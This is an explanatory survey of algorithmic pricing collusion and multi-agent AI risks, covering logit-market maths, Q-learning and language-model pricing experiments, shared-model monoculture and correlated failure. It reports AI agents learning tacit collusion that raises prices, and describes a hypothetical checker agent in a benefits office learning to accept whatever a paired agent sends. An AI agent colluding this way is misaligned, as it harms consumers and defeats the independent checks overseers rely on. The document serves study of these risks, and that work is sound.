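# Collusion among AI agents: algorithmic pricing, and the risks of many agents in financial and public institutions

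## What collusion is, and how groups of AI agents can fail

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when learning software reaches prices above the competitive level although nobody designed it to. Companies, banks and public bodies now hand decisions to agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents that work acceptably alone can still do harm together, and algorithmic collusion is one example. Rival sellers' agents may keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. In public institutions, fifty offices whose agents run on the same model may all misread the same form in the same week.

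Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing algorithms for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's main competition regulator. Online marketplaces spread the practice further. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study of Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors in a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items had automated their pricing.

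### Competitive, monopoly and supracompetitive prices

Much of the evidence on pricing agents comes from one small model of a market. Calvano and colleagues used it to simulate self-learning software, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls it the field's standard benchmark.

Two firms sell similar products. In each period both name a price at the same moment, and each consumer buys from firm 1, buys from firm 2 or buys nothing. Firm 1's share of the consumers is

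share₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 is the quality of each product. The lone 1 represents the outside option of buying nothing, whose quality is 0. The 0.25 measures differentiation, or how different the two products seem to consumers. The smaller it is, the more buyers a firm gains from a small price cut. Economists call this kind of demand logit. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm that charges p earns (p − 1) times its share.

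A slightly higher price brings in more on each sale and loses some sales. Setting the derivative of profit to zero shows that the two effects balance where

(p − 1) × (1 − own share) = 0.25

Both firms satisfy this at once at a price of 1.473, with a profit of 0.223 each. This is the competitive price, or Nash price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. If one owner buys both firms, the owner loses a sale only when a customer stops buying altogether, not when the customer switches from one product to the other. The firms' combined share therefore replaces the firm's own share in the condition. The solution is then the monopoly price of 1.925, which maximises the firms' joint profit and gives each firm a profit of 0.337. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) both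 use these two prices as benchmarks.

At a price of 1.925, consumers pay about 31% more than at the competitive price of 1.473, and 27 in every 100 buy nothing, compared with 6 at the competitive price.

Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive, whether it results from a conspiracy, a badly estimated demand curve, or something else.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

At the monopoly price of 1.925, each firm earns about 50% more than under competition, but without a deterrent, each has reason to undercut the other. If one firm stays at 1.925, the other maximizes its profit by cutting its price to about 1.66. It then takes 62% of all consumers and earns about 0.41, while the firm it undercuts earns less than it would under competition.

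| Situation | Price | Share of consumers | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the competitive price | 1.473 | 47% each | 0.223 each |
| Both firms at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 36% each | 0.337 each |
| One firm cheats: the cheat | 1.66 | 62% | 0.412 |
| One firm cheats: its rival | 1.925 | 22% | 0.201 |

Firms can deal with the temptation to undercut each other by communicating and agreeing not to, which is explicit collusion. In tacit collusion, prices stay high without an agreement because each firm expects to be punished for undercutting. Explicit cartels also need this threat, since courts won't enforce a price-fixing agreement. The distinction matters more for competition law, which mostly targets the agreement, than for whether undercutting is profitable.

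Software can facilitate either kind of collusion. The CMA, following the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, describes four ways this can happen. First, sellers may agree on prices themselves and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did on Amazon in a 2016 case. Second, they may give confidential data to a common supplier, which uses everyone's data to make its recommendations. Third, each seller may separately adopt software that predictably follows rivals' price rises and punishes their cuts, so that nobody expects to gain by undercutting. Fourth, agents instructed only to maximise profit may arrive at high prices on their own, in which case an investigator would find no evidence of collusion in anyone's e-mails.

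### When a high price can hold

Suppose the two firms compete repeatedly and can see each other's past prices. Both charge 1.925 until one undercuts the other, and then both charge 1.473 forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger, and Tran and Yu trace it to James Friedman's work of 1971. The threat is credible because once both firms charge 1.473, neither can earn more by changing only its own price.

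Let D be the profit from cheating once, M the collusive profit and N the competitive profit. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a period later. With δ = 0.9, a pound next period counts for 90 pence now. A firm that keeps to the high price earns M in every period, which is worth

M + δM + δ²M + … = M / (1 − δ)

A firm that cheats earns D once and N from then on, which is worth

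D + δN / (1 − δ)

Cheating does not pay if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives M ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N)

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later period. In the logit market the threshold is (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2230), or about 0.39. At a discount factor of 0.95, continuing to collude is worth 6.75 and cheating is worth 4.65.

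A threshold of 0.39 is easy to meet, since a firm that reprices every week and discounts the future at 10% a year has a discount factor above 0.99. But the grim trigger is an extreme punishment, and weaker ones require more patience. If the rival responds to cheating by charging the competitive price for one period and then returns to the high price, the threshold becomes (D − M) / (M − N), about 0.65. If punishment is permanent but the rival needs two periods to notice, the cheating firm earns D twice and the threshold is about 0.63. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes shortens that delay, which makes a high price easier to sustain. Having more rivals makes it harder. Tran and Yu apply the same formula to a model of traders with private information and find that the threshold rises from 0.529 with two traders to 0.571 with three.

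So impatience seldom stops firms from colluding. The condition shows only that a high price *can* last once both firms charge it and expect to be punished for undercutting. The same logic also allows permanent competition and many prices in between, and the formula doesn't explain how two firms that never talk would settle on one of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether learning software can reach a high price on its own.

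### The profit index, and what it leaves out

Experimenters need a common scale for their results. The profit index sets competitive profit at 0 and monopoly profit at 1:

index = (profit − N) / (M − N) = (profit − 0.223) / 0.114

If both firms charge 1.70, each earns 0.304 and the profit index is about 0.71. A price index would be 0.5, because 1.70 is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The two indexes are not interchangeable, since profit changes little near its peak. Both can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If both firms charge 2.40, they lose so many customers that they earn less than under competition, so their profit index is below 0 even though their price index is above 2.

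A high index does not establish collusion in the economist's sense. Calvano and colleagues use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices up. They illustrate the difference with a 2008 study by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, whose learning algorithms chose how much to produce and held output below the competitive level. The algorithms restricted output even more when they had no memory and cared only about the current period. Such algorithms cannot punish anyone, so their behaviour looks more like a failure to learn than collusion.

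The literature often uses "collusion" more loosely than Harrington does. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes supracompetitive pricing from the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains it, but then uses "algorithmic collusion" to mean supracompetitive prices, however they arise. This broad sense leaves open whether there is enforcement, meaning a response by rivals that makes a price cut unprofitable.

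A consumer pays 1.70 whether the firms' agents collude or misread their market, but Tran and Yu argue that the difference matters for the remedy, since breaking up an enforced cartel is a different task from correcting mistaken agents. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would soon drop software that grossly fails to optimise, so mistaken high prices should not last. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because when both firms' programs mistakenly price too high, both firms earn more than they would under competition. An owner who looks only at the accounts sees a program doing well, and would have to try a price cut to discover the error.

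### From markets to institutions

High prices are one way a group of agents can go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals coincide.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Without the special training, they failed in 2 of 40. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the result shows that miscoordination can happen this way, but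 not how often it would. A similar failure could occur in a tax office if two agents exchanged deadlines and one read 03/04 as the third of April while the other read it as the fourth of March.

In a conflict, the agents' goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. For example, AI assistants that constantly look for better deals could move their owners' savings between products so quickly that they cause a bank run, even though each assistant is serving its owner faithfully. Hammond and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not report a case of it happening.

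Hammond and colleagues define collusion as cooperation where people wanted none. Two banks whose agents keep loan rates high would be an example in a market, but the definition also covers cooperation outside markets and requires no profit motive. In a benefits office, for example, one agent might approve payments while a second checks the approvals. If the checker learns to accept whatever the first agent sends, the two are cooperating at the expense of the office that relied on their independence.

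The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may also be less clear when the parties are machines. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. Two copies of one model might settle on the same price because they process the same facts in the same way, without anything recognisable as a conversation.

### Language-model agents

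A large language model is a system trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. A language-model agent uses such a model to make decisions. In Tran and Yu's version of the pricing game, a program calls the model once per period with a prompt that describes the market in plain language and sets the goal of maximising total profit. The prompt also lists both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 30 periods, and includes the note the agent wrote to itself in the previous period. It does not mention collusion or punishment. The model returns a price and a new note of at most 60 words. The model keeps no memory between calls, so it can carry a strategy from one period to the next only through the price history and the note.

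Earlier pricing software either followed rules written by a programmer, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by one cent, or found its own rules by trial and error. The best-studied learning method, Q-learning, starts with no knowledge of the market and keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. The algorithms Calvano and colleagues studied typically needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions before their behaviour settled. At one price change a day, 100,000 repetitions would take 274 years. A firm could train the program in a simulator first, but the result would then depend on how well the simulator matches the market.

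Language models remove that obstacle. As Garra notes, they come already trained on broad data, and a firm can use one in many markets through written instructions, without costly training for each. But they are hard to interpret and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. If every price, cost and valuation in the logit market rises tenfold, the economics are unchanged, but a language model may behave differently, so the experimental design that Garra follows varies the currency unit between runs.

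Putting such agents in sequence creates a further hazard, because an error in one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round they tested whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of the styles were meant to distort the text (one was humorous), and today's models are far stronger, so a file passing through a modern public office would not lose accuracy at the same rate, but errors might still accumulate in the same way.

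Agents deployed side by side can suffer correlated failure, in which many make the same error at the same time because they share a model, data or instructions. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, because only well-funded developers can afford to train a leading model. For example, ten banks might each use an agent that wrongly accepts one forged document in a hundred. If the agents' errors are independent, a forgery that gets past the first bank will almost certainly be caught at the second, but if all ten banks use the same model in the same way, it will get past them all. Each bank's error rate is 1% in both cases, so a supervisor who tests the banks one at a time cannot see the difference. Buying models from different developers helps less than this example suggests, because the models learn from heavily overlapping data and will make some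 of the same mistakes.

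## What theory predicts about pricing algorithms and shared models

Tacit collusion depends on the threat of punishment, but since 2019 economists and computer scientists have built models in which pricing software raises prices without that threat. In some related models of shared tools more generally, a tool that improves each user's decisions makes the group's decisions worse.

### A fast firm and a slow one

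Online shops reprice at very different speeds. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within an hour, one repriced daily, and two repriced weekly, early on Sunday morning. When a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for that product more often than usual over the next three days.

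Brown and MacKay use a simple two-firm market to work out what the gap in speed does to competition. Production costs nothing, and each firm sells

quantity = 1 − own price + rival's price

Given the rival's price, a firm earns the most by charging (1 + rival's price)/2. If both firms set their prices at the same time and cannot revise them, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now suppose firm 1 sets its price once a week, while firm 2 can reprice at any moment. Firm 2 will answer any price p₁ with (1 + p₁)/2, and firm 1 knows this. Firm 1's profit is therefore

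p₁ × (1 − p₁ + (1 + p₁)/2) = p₁ × (1.5 − 0.5p₁)

which peaks at a price of 1.5. Firm 2 replies with 1.25. Both firms earn more than before: 1.125 for the slow one and about 1.56 for the fast one.

If firm 2 kept its price at 1.25, firm 1 would do better to cut its own from 1.5 to 1.125 and earn 1.27. But firm 2 would then cut its price to 1.06, leaving firm 1 with a profit of only 1.05, so firm 1 stays at 1.5. Firm 2 would choose 1.06 because that price earns it the most at that moment, not to punish firm 1, and a firm with no memory and no interest in the future would do the same. Because this response still makes firm 1's price cut unprofitable, an investigator who cut a price and saw the rival follow could easily mistake ordinary competition for a cartel.

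The effect depends on the difference in speed. If firm 2 can revise only once, halfway through the week, the prices are 1.2 and 1.1. If firm 1 buys equally fast software, both prices return to 1 and both firms are worse off. Firm 1 therefore has a reason to stay slow, even though firm 2 gains more from the difference in speed.

Equal speed does not restore competition if both firms also commit to formulas that respond to each other's prices. Suppose each firm's program charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both prices settle at 1.5, which is the monopoly price in this market, and each firm earns 1.5. If one firm overrides its program and charges 1.2, the other's formula produces 1.4, and the firm that cut its price earns only 1.44. Brown and MacKay show that linear formulas can support prices up to the fully collusive level. But different formulas support different prices, and the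 theory doesn't determine which ones firms would pick.

The argument requires the slow firm to understand how its rival's program will react, and the program to stay in place long enough for the slow firm to rely on it. The retail data fit the prediction that slower firms charge more. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason for these differences, although the slower retailers may also have less price-sensitive customers. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that average prices were 5% higher than they would be if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. This effect is much smaller than in the two-firm example.

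Brown and MacKay also point out that pricing algorithms could make ordinary cartels less stable. Cartels usually punish cheating by returning to competition. Algorithms weaken that punishment because competition is more profitable when one firm can change its prices faster than the other.

### Learning without threats

The firms in that example know exactly how customers respond to prices. Software that has to learn needs some other standard of good performance, and computer scientists often use regret. A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rival actually charged:

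regret = max over p of Σ u(p, qₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, qₜ)

Here pₜ is the seller's price in round t, qₜ is the rival's price, u is the seller's profit in one round, and the sums run over all T rounds. Suppose one customer a day buys from the cheaper of two shops. Over ten days, the rival charges £10 on seven days and £4 on three. A shop that charges £3 every day makes £30. If it had charged £9 every day, it would have sold on seven days and made £63, so its regret is £33.

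A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. Many standard learning methods have this guarantee. But the definition of regret takes the rival's past prices as given, so it ignores how the rival would have reacted if the algorithm had set different prices.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when one seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm and a second seller, the optimiser, then looks for the most profitable way to compete with it. The optimiser may use a strategy that cannot threaten the learner because it ignores the learner's prices, such as drawing each price at random from a fixed list.

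For example, suppose a buyer will pay up to £10 and always chooses the cheaper seller, with prices in whole pounds and no costs. Competition would push the price down to £1 or £2. Instead, the optimiser charges either £10 or £5 each round, with equal probability. The learner could charge £4 and win every sale, earning £4 a round, or charge £9 and win half the time, earning £4.50 on average. No other price does better than £9, so a no-regret learner ends up charging £9 almost always. The buyer then pays £5 in half the rounds and £9 in the other half, or £7 on average. The optimiser earns an average of £2.50 a round, far more than it would under competition.

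Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a general version of this. The learner can use any no-regret algorithm, and the optimiser can use any strategy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Prices then settle at a constant fraction of the monopoly price, and both sellers share the gains. The fraction they can prove is small, but their numerical results suggest the true fraction is at least 2/e, or about 74%.

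It is debatable whether the learner is harmless. In the example, the optimiser could charge £8 and take every sale for a while, but the learner would soon learn that £7 beats £8, and prices would fall. The learner's ability to adapt makes lasting undercutting unattractive. The learner only adjusts its price to raise its own profit, but the optimiser has much the same incentive not to undercut as it would if someone had programmed the learner to retaliate.

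The result also requires only one seller to have low regret. The coin-tossing optimiser would have earned £8 a round by charging £8 against the learner's £9, so its regret is £5.50 a round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) uses a stricter measure, calibrated regret, which measures how much a seller could have gained by replacing each price it used with some other price. Two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret and still charge supracompetitive prices, so an audit that examined both would catch the optimiser. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that, in the market where the cheaper seller wins every sale, prices converge to the competitive level if both sellers use certain common no-regret methods.

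The model has two sellers, and the total amount sold does not fall as prices rise. Each seller also sees the probability of every price its rival might charge, whereas a real seller would have to infer those probabilities from the prices it observes.

### Two sellers with the same adviser

The two sellers in these models need not have anything in common. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) consider two sellers who both follow the same language model's advice on whether to charge a high or a low price.

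A number r between 1 and 2 measures how profitable high prices are. If both sellers charge the high price, each earns 2r, and if both charge the low price, each earns 2. If they differ, the low-price seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r. With r = 1.5, these profits are 3, 2, 3.5 and 1.5, respectively. A seller then earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does, but both sellers earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low price.

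Two parameters describe the language model. Its propensity, θ, is the probability that it leans towards high prices in a given round, and the leaning is the same for both sellers. Its output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches the leaning. Fidelity ranges from 0.5, where the advice is random, to 1, where both sellers always get the same advice.

After every batch of rounds, the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. If sellers told to charge the high price earned more profit on average than those told to charge the low price, the retraining raises θ.

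When θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, a seller with high-price advice probably faces a rival with the same advice and earns 2.62 on average. A seller with low-price advice probably faces a low-price rival and earns 2.38. High prices are associated with higher profit in the data, so retraining raises θ, even though each seller would earn more by switching to the low price. The higher profit comes from the rival's high price, but retraining treats it as an effect of the advice.

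If fidelity is low, the sellers often receive different advice, and the data reveal how well undercutting pays. Cao and Hu derive the threshold between the two cases:

ρ* = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

For r = 1.5, the fidelity threshold is about 0.789. Below it, the model's propensity θ falls to zero from any starting point, and both sellers end up charging mostly low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. With fidelity at 0.85, θ falls to zero if it starts below 0.154, and moves to 0.846 and stays there if it starts above. In the second case, each seller charges the high price about 74% of the time, and the occasional low prices would make the pattern harder to detect. With perfect fidelity, the model always ends up recommending high prices.

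Frequent retraining can prevent this by accident, because small batches are noisy and may push the model below the tipping point. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each batch size, all starting from θ = 0.5. When they retrained after every round, 15% of the runs ended with high prices, compared with 70% for batches of 4 rounds and 100% for batches of 64.

Cao and Hu argue that firms increase fidelity when they set a language model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, close to zero to get consistent answers. They also suggest that infrequent model updates act like large batches.

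Retraining is the least realistic part of this model. AI companies do train on some user data, but the policies that Cao and Hu cite do not show that any provider adjusts its pricing advice according to sellers' profits. Pricing records would also be a tiny part of the data used to train a general-purpose AI model. A provider that did use them could avoid the error by comparing sellers whose rivals charged the same price. The model also leaves out the sales history that real sellers would include in their questions.

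Cao and Hu (2026), in *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, a June revision of the same paper, add that anything that weakens the link between the shared leaning and actual prices favours competition. For example, sellers could use different providers or follow the advice less often. But in experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing a large model with a small one can reinforce high prices, because the small one follows the large one's lead.

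### Better forecasts can break a cartel

Algorithms also predict demand, and Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker argued in 2019 that better predictions can make collusion harder. A cartel that forecasts well can adjust its prices to market conditions, but its members also learn when cheating would pay best. The profit from undercutting grows with current demand, while the loss from punishment depends on later demand.

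In the logit market, for example, undercutting the monopoly price earns a firm an extra 0.074 once, and a permanent return to competition then costs it 0.114 in each later period. With a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses have a present value of 0.114, which is more than the gain, so undercutting doesn't pay when demand is normal. But a firm that foresees a period with 80% more customers than usual would gain 0.134 by undercutting in that period, so the monopoly price no longer holds. Firms that couldn't foresee the boom would have kept to the monopoly price.

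Few firms are that impatient. With a discount factor of 0.95, the punishment costs about 2.2, and demand would have to be almost 30 times its normal level for cheating to be profitable. Better forecasts are therefore most likely to help consumers where collusion was already fragile.

The argument also assumes that firms use their forecasts to compete. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) considers whether a firm would deliberately accept less accurate predictions to match its rival's.

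### A better tool for each, a worse result for all

Sharing an algorithm can also cause harm outside pricing. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) modeled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

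Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms will choose the algorithm, even though both would have hired better people if neither had used it. One condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first has a less accurate ranking. The other is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second.

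In a small example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Human rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for humans and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

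| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both relied on their staff. The firm that hires second loses out because it uses the same ranking as the first firm, so it gets that ranking's second choice, including any mistakes. An independent ranking would give it a new chance to spot a good candidate the first firm overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

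The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. However, an applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates may still be turned down everywhere.

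Identical agents can also interfere with each other when they would do best by acting differently, as when two firms consider entering a market with room for only one. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that learning agents with identical starting points cannot take on different roles in symmetric games of this kind, and that small differences in their design do not fix this.

### When many agents err together

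Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is about average performance under normal conditions. Sharing a model affects the severity of the worst outcomes more than it affects that average.

Suppose an institution runs 100 agents, and each makes an error on 5% of its tasks. On average, five agents err at any one time. If their errors are independent, the number who err together follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of 20 or more is

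Σ (from k = 20 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If the agents err as one, all 100 fail together 5% of the time. The average is still five errors, but a disaster that would practically never have happened now happens once in every 20 rounds.

Real agents will usually fall somewhere in between, and even a small amount of shared error can make simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose that 1% of the time something like a misleading form causes all 100 agents to err at once, and that their other errors are independent. Each agent still errs 5% of the time. The probability that at least 20 err together is now about 1%, roughly 100,000 times higher than with full independence, although only a fifth of each agent's errors have a common cause.

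Common safeguards also lose their value when agents make the same errors. If three agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, and the institution has paid for two extra agents that don't improve accuracy.

### What the models leave to measurement

These models show what can happen under their assumptions, but applying them to a real market requires data. For example, to tell Brown and MacKay's mechanism from a cartel, an investigator needs to know how far a firm lowers its price after a rival cuts its own. A competing firm goes no lower than the price that maximizes its current profit, while a firm punishing its rival may go lower and sacrifice some profit for a while. The investigator needs a good estimate of demand to tell the two apart.

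Researchers can study shared pricing advice by asking a language model the same question many times and measuring how often it recommends a high price and how closely its answers to two sellers agree. Outsiders cannot observe whether providers retrain their models on sellers' profits. Testing for correlated failure requires giving many agents the same cases and counting how often they fail together.

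Several of the models also allow more than one stable outcome. Two firms with pricing formulas could settle at many different prices, and Cao and Hu's language model can end up recommending mostly high prices or mostly low ones. The equations give the possible outcomes, but which one a particular pair of agents reaches depends on how they start and how they learn.

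## Simulations of self-learning pricing software

Researchers simulated learning sellers for years before 2020, but most of those studies reported prices and profits without the strategies behind them. Calvano and colleagues also examined the strategies, and found that their two programs learned to respond to each other's price cuts by cutting their own prices. The programs had no information about the market, no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. This was the first strong evidence that software can learn tacit collusion unaided. Most of the debate since then has been about what this implies for real firms.

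### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps its running estimates in a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. In the pricing game, the situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. After charging price p in situation s, the program updates a single cell:

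new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max over p′ of Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit the firm has just earned, δ is the discount factor, and s′ is the situation that results. The maximum is the highest value in the row for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new information.

For example, suppose each firm can charge only the competitive price of 1.473 or the monopoly price of 1.925. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) uses this simplified market to analyse the method. Each firm earns 0.3375 if both prices are high and 0.2229 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 0.3679 and the other 0.1180. Every row of the table starts with the total discounted profit each price would earn against a rival that picks at random forever. With δ = 0.95, that is 4.555 for the high price and 5.908 for the low one.

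Now both programs happen to try the high price in the same period. With α = 0.15, the cell for the high price becomes

0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764

The low price still looks better to the program. If the rival had charged the low price instead, the same cell would have moved to 4.731. Successful and failed attempts at cooperation therefore produce values that differ by only 0.033, in a table whose entries are around 5, so the program needs many visits to the cell to tell them apart.

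A program learns about a price only by charging it, so it has to experiment. Calvano and colleagues had each program pick a price at random with probability e^(−βt) in period t, and otherwise pick the price with the highest value. In their main experiment β was 0.000004. At that rate a program chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

A single Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy if it experiments enough. That guarantee doesn't hold for two Q-learners in one market, because each keeps changing the environment the other is trying to learn. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to see how they behave.

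### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues used the logit market with a discount factor of 0.95. The programs chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembered both prices from the previous period, so each program's table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 cells. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and a session ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. This took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how long the programs experimented.

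The profit index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole range of learning and experimentation rates, and averaged 0.85 in the main experiment. When both programs settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78, which gives an index of about 0.87.

The researchers also tested cases where collusion could not be profitable. With a discount factor of 0.35, too low for even the grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price, the index fell to 0.16. An index of 0.12 can arise just because the competitive price is not on the list and the programs use the next one up. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish rivals, also earned little more than competitive profits. The programs therefore more or less competed when competition was the only rational strategy, so a general inability to learn is unlikely to explain their high prices elsewhere.

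Adding firms weakened collusion but did not end it. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Part of that drop may reflect poorer learning, since a fourth firm expands the table to more than 750,000 cells. With more experimentation, the index for three firms rose to about 0.75. Early laboratory studies with people had found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four, although some later studies found more collusion.

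Halving one firm's costs reduced the index only to 0.76, and random swings in demand reduced it to between 0.70 and 0.80. Letting one firm enter and leave the market at random lowered the index most, to below 0.60, and made a sizeable share of price cuts profitable. The programs in these tests could not see demand before they set their prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learners that could observe the shocks adapted their prices to them, and patient ones charged more when demand was high.

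### The forced price cut

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until both had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. After that, they let both programs follow their learned strategies again.

Suppose both firms charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. Forcing one firm to cut its price to 1.58 raises its profit to about 0.355 for that period. In the next period the rival drops to roughly 1.55, the first firm stays near that price, and each earns about 0.25. Prices usually return to their original level within five to seven periods. The cut earns the first firm an extra 0.03 at first but loses it 0.07 in the next period alone. In the main experiment, more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

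Small price cuts are more telling. If the first firm cuts only to 1.74, both programs drop to about 1.55 in the next period, whereas a system that simply drifted back to its resting point would have raised its prices. Across the different settings, harsher responses were associated with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

Still, the punishment is mild, since each firm earns more during the price war than it would under competition. Each program's strategy was a best response to the other's in only half of the sessions, though the average loss from falling short of this was just 0.2%. Den Boer and colleagues note that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern of prices after a forced cut. The pattern shows that undercutting these programs is unprofitable, but it does not show that they use a scheme of rewards and punishments.

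### Firms that move in turn

Competing sellers are unlikely to reprice at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018), two Q-learners took turns setting prices, so each price stood for two periods. The products were identical, and the cheaper firm made every sale, selling 1 − p units at price p. With no costs, the monopoly price was 0.5. Each program chose among seven prices based only on its rival's current price, so its table had 49 cells, one for each pairing of the two firms' prices.

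In 667 of 1,000 runs, after 500,000 periods, profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could do better against the other's strategy. In 241 of these runs, the firms charged the monopoly price of 0.5. When Klein forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled downward and the firm lost more than it had gained from the cut. After a few periods, the price jumped back to 0.5.

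When Klein allowed 25 prices, the programs instead undercut each other in small steps until the price was low, then one of them raised it sharply and the cycle began again. Within a run, the same program always made this costly increase, and the other profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but almost none of the runs ended in an equilibrium. Stable collusion in this market depended on a short list of prices, but average prices were high even with the longer list. Economists have observed similar cycles in petrol prices.

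### Decades of training

Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 periods on average at the middle of the range of settings. Even a firm that repriced every 15 minutes would need 24 years to complete that many. Collusive profits hundreds of thousands of periods away are also worth practically nothing at the programs' discount factor of 0.95, which reduces the value of profit 100 periods away to 0.6% of its face value.

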